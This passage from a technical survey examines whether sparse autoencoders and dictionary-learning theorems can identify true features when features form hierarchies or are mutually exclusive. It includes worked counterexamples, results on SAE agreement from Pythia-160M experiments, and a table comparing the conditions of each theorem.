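- among samples with one feature, the share that also contains any given other feature is far below 1/√m;
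- the feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

The limit on co-occurrence rules out hierarchies by a wide margin. For 16,384 features, 1/√m is about 0.8%, but in a strict hierarchy the parent appears in 100% of the samples that contain the child. Even if exceptions lowered this to 95%, it would still be far too high. The limit also excludes some independent features, because a feature that fires in 5% of all samples fires in about 5% of the samples with any independent feature.

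For rare features, however, the condition is less restrictive than the bounded-moment condition of Arora and colleagues. If all features fire at a rate of k/m, a conditional rate of 1/√m corresponds to a lift of √m/k. With 16,384 features and six active at a time, this lift is about 21, and it grows with the size of the dictionary. The lift in a strict hierarchy would be m/k, or about 2,700.

Chen and colleagues saw recovery fail near this limit in simulations that used SAEs with 2,048 latents and data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features active at a time. The limit was therefore about 6%, which corresponds to a lift of about 5 if all features fired equally often. These simulations show that the training method breaks down near the limit, but not that other methods would.

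Their identifiability theorem does not assume that supports are random or that the number of features is known. Any dictionary that fits the data and satisfies the theorem's conditions either approximately matches the one with the fewest features or splits some of those features into several columns that can be recombined.

This uniqueness applies only among dictionaries that satisfy the conditions, and those conditions could exclude the true dictionary in favour of a wrong one. In the running example, the true dictionary violates the limit on co-occurrence. The absorbed dictionary satisfies that limit because its two columns never fire together, and it is excluded only because its directions are not nearly perpendicular. Absorbing latents in language models, such as the one for "short", may have nearly perpendicular directions. If a whole dictionary of such latents satisfied the conditions,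 the theorem would identify the absorbed features and exclude the true ones.

### Training with a target firing rate

The training method of Chen and colleagues adjusts each latent's bias, the constant added before the ReLU, so that the latent fires at a chosen rate, and uses no sparsity penalty. The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with fixed biases, a smooth approximation of the ReLU and random feature directions. In this version, the latents' outputs are also so small that the latents do not influence one another.

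Each latent starts in a random direction. If there are enough latents, one of them is closer to a given feature than to any other feature, and it fires mostly on samples that contain the given feature. Training moves the latent towards an average of the samples on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. If other features rarely occur with the given one, this average points close to the given feature. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every feature has a latent close to its direction after a constant number of rounds.

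In a strict hierarchy, the same update moves even a perfect child latent away from the child feature's direction. The latent fires only on samples that contain both parent and child, so when the two features have equal strengths, the average of those samples points in the merged direction. This failure resembles absorption, but it comes from averaging correlated samples rather than from a sparsity penalty.

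The theorem also requires that all features fire at similar rates, up to logarithmic factors, and that the SAE is extremely wide. With 384 features, three equally strong active features per sample and a target firing rate of 1%, the required width is about 384 million latents. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues needed at most about three latents per feature.

They attribute this difference to interactions between latents, which the theorem leaves out. In ordinary training, once one latent reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from the remaining error, so training pushes other latents toward it less. This could also help in a hierarchy, because if one latent already reconstructs the parent in samples with both features, only the child remains for another latent to learn. The theorem does not establish that this happens.

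The version with a single target firing rate recovered far fewer of the rarer features once they fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target rate, still recovered many of them at ratios below 0.1. Separate target rates could therefore help recover a child feature that is much rarer than its parent, but they would not stop the parent from entering the average.

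Chen and colleagues also applied the grouped version to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The grouped version learned more similar latents across repeated training runs than an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, but an SAE with an L1 penalty was more consistent than the grouped version in three of four comparisons. Consistency is weak evidence of recovery, since repeated runs could all learn the same absorbed dictionary.

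## When dependent supports still determine one dictionary

No recovery proof described so far covers a strict child feature. But in the running example, the column test of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan would accept the child's direction if an exhaustive search supplied it, so the samples can contain more information than the fast algorithms extract. With unlimited computing time, recovery depends on whether the pattern of co-occurrence leaves only one dictionary that fits the samples. For a strict child, the supports alone never settle this, and the answer depends on the assumptions about the coefficients.

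### Every three features together

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that samples can determine the dictionary, up to the order and sign of its columns, even when the supports are almost arbitrary. They assume that each non-zero coefficient is randomly 1 or −1, and that every group of three features fires together in at least a small share of the samples (the triple condition). The dictionary must also have the restricted isometry property, which means that any weighted sum of up to k columns has nearly the length it would have if the columns were perpendicular. The number of active features can be almost proportional to n.

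The required share can be tiny, because the number of samples needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to it. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, about 34 of 16,384 features are active at a time, so three independent features with average firing rates would fire together about once in 110 million samples. According to Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, earlier uniqueness results for arbitrary supports required every possible support to appear at least once. With six active features out of 16,384, that would be about 3 × 10²² supports.

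The proof applies the column test to a fine grid of candidate directions. With these coefficients, a true column's inner products are close to −1, 0 or 1. A wrong direction can match them only if it has an inner product of about 1/2 with several features and the other features contribute almost nothing.

Suppose two such features always fire together. Their contributions of 1/2 then either add up to 1 or cancel, so the candidate looks like a true column. To catch this case, the test averages the samples whose inner product with the candidate is close to 1. For a true column, the other features cancel and the average has a length of about 1. For this false candidate, the average is the sum of the two features and has a length of about 1.41, which the test rejects because it is above 1.1.

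A candidate can also have an inner product of 1/2 with three or four features, but not more, because its length is 1. The triple condition guarantees samples in which at least three of these features fire together. In some of these samples, their contributions sum to 3/2 or more, which no true column produces.

### Four features that fire in pairs

Co-occurrence of every pair is not enough. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show this with four perpendicular features A₁ to A₄. Every sample contains exactly two of them, each of the six pairs is equally likely, and the coefficients are 1 or −1 at random. They then define four other directions:

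B₁ = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)
B₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)
B₃ = ½(A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)
B₄ = ½(A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)

These directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each sum or difference of two A directions is also a sum or difference of two B directions.

| Active pair | Sum of the two | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | B₁ + B₂ | B₃ + B₄ |
| A₁ and A₃ | B₁ + B₄ | B₂ + B₃ |
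| A₁ and A₄ | B₁ + B₃ | B₂ + B₄ |
| A₂ and A₃ | B₁ − B₃ | B₂ − B₄ |
| A₂ and A₄ | B₁ − B₄ | B₂ − B₃ |
| A₃ and A₄ | B₁ − B₂ | B₄ − B₃ |

Every pair of B directions appears twice in the table, so the B pairs are equally likely too. The two dictionaries produce exactly the same distribution of samples, although every B direction is at least 60 degrees from every A direction, so no method could tell them apart, however much data it had. The number of dictionaries that fit grows exponentially with the number of such four-feature blocks.

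This is hard to detect from pairwise statistics. Each feature fires in half of the samples and each pair in a sixth, so the lift is 0.67, below the value of 1 for independent features. The cosine overlap is 1/3, the level at which the average fourth power stops peaking along the features. Here the average fourth power is the same in every direction within the space of the four features.

The example does not contradict the proofs that limit lift, because those proofs also assume that every feature is rare. If the four features were all silent in 99% of samples and fired two at a time in the rest, the lift would be 67.

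Any of the following samples would also remove the ambiguity by ruling out the B dictionary, if the number of active columns or the size of the coefficients is fixed in advance. A sample with A₁ alone needs all four B columns at a strength of 1/2. A sample with A₁ + A₂ + A₃ needs one B column at 3/2 and the others at 1/2 or −1/2. A sample with unequal strengths, such as A₁ + 1.3A₂, also needs all four B columns.

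### Hierarchy and exclusion under the two conditions

If the coefficients can vary in size, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan replace the triple condition with a separation condition. For every feature and every small group of other features, at least a small share of the samples must contain the feature and none of the group. These samples allow the column test to reject wrong candidates. The permitted group size grows only as a power of log m. The coefficients follow the same rules as in their recovery proof.

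A strict hierarchy violates the separation condition but can satisfy the triple condition, provided that the parent and child sometimes fire together with each of the other features. When the coefficients are 1 or −1, the samples can therefore determine a strict child even though the fast algorithms miss it.

Mutual exclusion, by contrast, satisfies the separation condition, which only requires features to appear apart, but violates the triple condition, because no sample contains "starts with S" and "starts with T" together with a third feature.

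First-letter features show both patterns. "Short" never appears without "starts with S", and "starts with S" never appears with "starts with T", so neither theorem applies even if the signs are random. However, the triple condition seems stronger than the proof needs. The proof uses it to reject a candidate with an inner product of 1/2 with three or four features. A sample with exactly one of these features contributes 1/2, which the test also rejects. The argument therefore appears to work whenever, for each group of three or four features, some samples contain exactly one of them.

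Hierarchies with exclusive siblings can meet this weaker requirement. In any such group, a feature with no ancestor in the group can fire while the others are off, as "starts with S" does on words other than "short". So when coefficients are 1 or −1, neither pattern seems to prevent the samples from determining the dictionary. But both theorems rely on random signs, and SAE coefficients are usually non-negative.

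### Why sparsity alone cannot fix a strict child

The tilt that leaves a strict child's direction undetermined when strengths are normally distributed works for any strengths, unless something restricts the coefficients. If p is the parent's direction and c the child's, with coefficients x_p and x_c, then for any number t,

x_p·p + x_c·c = (x_p − t·x_c)·p + x_c·(c + t·p).

No sample needs more active features in the tilted dictionary, because the parent is already active whenever the child is.

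This limits any uniqueness theorem whose only restriction on the solution is the number of active features. For example, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any sparsity-constrained algorithm that reconstructs the data recovers the original dictionary and sparse codes, up to natural symmetries. Such an algorithm could reconstruct strictly hierarchical data with a tilted child, so strict hierarchies cannot satisfy these conditions.

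In a soft hierarchy, some samples contain the child without its parent. These samples are evidence against the tilted dictionary, because they need only c in the true dictionary but both columns in the tilted one. If such a sample already has the maximum of k active features, the tilted dictionary needs more than k to represent it.

For a strict child, the restriction has to come from somewhere else:

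- If all coefficients are 1 or −1, the parent's new coefficient is 1 − t or 1 + t in size, depending on the signs. Both are possible values only if t = 0, so the child's direction is fixed.
- Non-negative coefficients limit the tilt in only one direction. Tilting the child towards the parent lowers the parent's coefficient, which may reach zero. Tilting it away raises the parent's coefficient and never breaks the rule.
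- Incoherence fixes the direction approximately. For 2,304 dimensions, with the constants used earlier, columns can have inner products of up to about 0.16. The child then lies within about 9 degrees of perpendicular to its parent, on either side.

The last restriction, incoherence, would select the wrong child if the model's own features for related properties overlap more than it allows, as the word directions in the network of Prieto and colleagues do.

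### Agreement between trained SAEs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same decoder columns and latent activations, up to order and sign. This definition leaves out the true features, so researchers can check it on a real language model, where they don't know those features.

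The main assumption about supports is "sufficient richness". For any latent, there must be a nonzero chance that two random samples share only that latent. For any two latents i and j, there must also be a nonzero chance that one sample contains i, another contains j, and the two have no latents in common.

Three further conditions apply to both SAEs:

1. The reconstruction error is small for almost every activation.
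2. For any two samples that occur, the latents active in either one have nearly perpendicular columns, in the sense of the restricted isometry property. Nelson and colleagues call this approximate, because the full property covers every combination of latents, including ones that never occur.
3. The coefficients on each support fill a region of positive volume, so none of them is an exact function of the others.

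Under these conditions, the two SAEs must nearly agree, and the difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

The proof first matches supports between the two SAEs. The samples with a given support in one SAE lie close to a k-dimensional subspace, and some support in the other SAE must span almost the same subspace. The proof then matches individual latents. If two supports share only latent i, their subspaces intersect only along the direction of i. The subspaces of the matching supports in the other SAE must intersect in nearly the same line, so those supports also share exactly one latent, with nearly the same direction as i.

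After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original third condition was too weak and replaced it. The formal proof covers the main argument but does not derive one of its inputs from the new condition. It needs only the part of the richness assumption about single shared latents, and only one of the two SAEs has to satisfy that part.

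Current SAEs are far from meeting the error condition. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, the theorem allows an error of at most about 0.7% of an activation's length. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 38%.

Their experiments are therefore more informative about stability than the theorem is. They repeatedly trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched the latents between runs. The table gives the average cosine between matched decoder columns, and the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

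| SAE trained on Pythia-160M | Cosine between matched columns | Shared active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, non-negative activations | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalised for overlapping columns | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with a multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative activations helped most. It removes the need for opposed pairs of latents, which violate the condition on perpendicular columns.

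The multi-step version reached a cosine similarity of 0.999 on artificial data with randomly drawn feature directions. But the supports in that data had no hierarchy, so the result is not evidence that SAEs agree when features are hierarchical.

### Agreeing on the absorbed dictionary

When true features form a strict hierarchy, two samples that share a child feature also share its parent. Such features therefore violate sufficient richness, and Arora and colleagues' clustering algorithm fails on them for the same reason.

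The assumption can hold in the soft hierarchy. If the parent is absent from 5% of the samples that contain the child, and samples are independent, about 10% of the pairs of samples that share the child do not share the parent. Some of these pairs must also have no other feature in common. The theorem requires only that such pairs have positive probability, though a real training run would need enough of them to influence the result.

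An absorbed dictionary can satisfy sufficient richness even when the hierarchy is strict. If the "short" latent fully absorbs the letter, it and the letter latent never fire together. Two occurrences of "short" in different contexts can then share only the "short" latent, and two other words starting with S can share only the letter latent.

The remaining conditions can also hold. In the running example, the two absorbed columns have a cosine of 0.71, which only loosely satisfies the condition on perpendicular columns. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2b has a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's probe. If the strengths of parent and child are always in the same ratio, the merged latent reconstructs their sum exactly, and its strength can vary freely.

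The theorem then implies that any other SAE that meets the remaining conditions with the same number of active latents must match the absorbed dictionary. The true dictionary doesn't qualify because it needs one more active latent whenever the child is present. Raising the limit on active latents by one would admit the true dictionary, but also the tilted ones. Chen and colleagues' uniqueness theorem can similarly favour an absorbed dictionary over the true one.

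If the strengths of parent and child vary independently, the merged latent no longer reconstructs every sample, and the theorem does not single it out. SAEs could still agree on an absorbed dictionary in practice, because the pressure for sparsity favors it in each run. Agreement between runs therefore does not show that the dictionary is correct. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to recover a particular true dictionary, and they describe agreement as a minimum requirement, since two SAEs with different features cannot both be right.

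### Two descriptions of one hierarchy

So far, the true features have been a parent and a child with separate directions. In the *HiPACE* model of Zhang and colleagues, each child has the direction v + α·r_i, so the features can be either the parent direction v and the residuals r_i, or the children's directions. Both descriptions fit every activation exactly. The table compares them for eight children that each fire independently at a rate of 2%, with α² = 0.25.

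| | Parent and residuals | Child directions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of columns | 9 | 8 |
| Cosine between columns | 0 for every pair | 1/(1 + α²) = 0.8 for every pair |
| Supports | Parent active whenever a residual is | Independent |
| Largest lift | 6.7 | 1 |
| Average number of active features | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The same activations violate independence in one description and incoherence in the other, so proofs that need both assumptions cover neither description. Whether a language model's features are dependent is therefore partly a matter of which directions count as features. Barak and colleagues' theorem does not need incoherence, so in principle it could cover the child directions if their coefficients had random signs.

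Preferring few active features or few columns selects the child directions. Preferring perpendicular columns selects the parent and residuals, but does not fully determine them. All activations lie in the eight-dimensional space spanned by the child directions, and v points about 10 degrees out of that space. If the activation space has other unused dimensions, v can point partly into one of those instead, and the dictionary still fits every sample once the residuals are adjusted to match.

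Two kinds of evidence would favour giving v its own column. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the parent is twice as strong when two children are active. If an activation instead contained "fruit" at the same strength whether a sentence mentioned one fruit or two, the sum of two child directions would contain too much of v. An activation that contained "fruit" without any particular fruit would also require a separate column for v. The first-letter task can provide only the second kind of evidence, because a token is never two words at once.

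When the samples fit both descriptions equally well, choosing between them requires evidence about how the model uses the directions. If v has the same effect on later computations whichever child supplied it, then v is a feature in the sense that the model uses that direction for one property. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues' intervention on the "short" latent provides such evidence for first letters. The evidence is weaker for categories of meaning, because Zhang and colleagues' intervention did not distinguish parents from children.

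### The theorems side by side

The table shows whether each theorem's conditions allow a given pattern among the true features. In the soft hierarchy, the child appears without its parent 5% of the time. The column on non-negative coefficients assumes that the supports satisfy the theorem's other conditions. A "no" means only that the theorem does not apply.

| Theorem | Result | Strict hierarchy | Soft hierarchy | Mutual exclusion | Non-negative coefficients |
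|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | Recovery | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues (2014), class Γ | Recovery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Arora and colleagues (2014), class D | Approximate recovery | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Recovery | No | No | No | No |
| Arora and colleagues (2015) | Recovery | No | No | Not as stated, but the error bounds allow it | No |
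| Barak and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Schramm and Steurer | Approximate recovery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, algorithm | Recovery | No | Only if some samples have random supports | Yes | No |
| Ruetz and Schnass | Recovery from a good start | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, training method | Recovery | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | Uniqueness among dictionaries that meet the conditions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
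| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, triple condition | Uniqueness | Yes, if every triple co-occurs | Yes, if every triple co-occurs | No | No |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, separation condition | Uniqueness | No | Yes, if the exceptions are varied enough | Yes | No |
| Nelson and colleagues | Agreement between two SAEs | No | Yes, if the child is sometimes the only shared feature | Yes | Yes |
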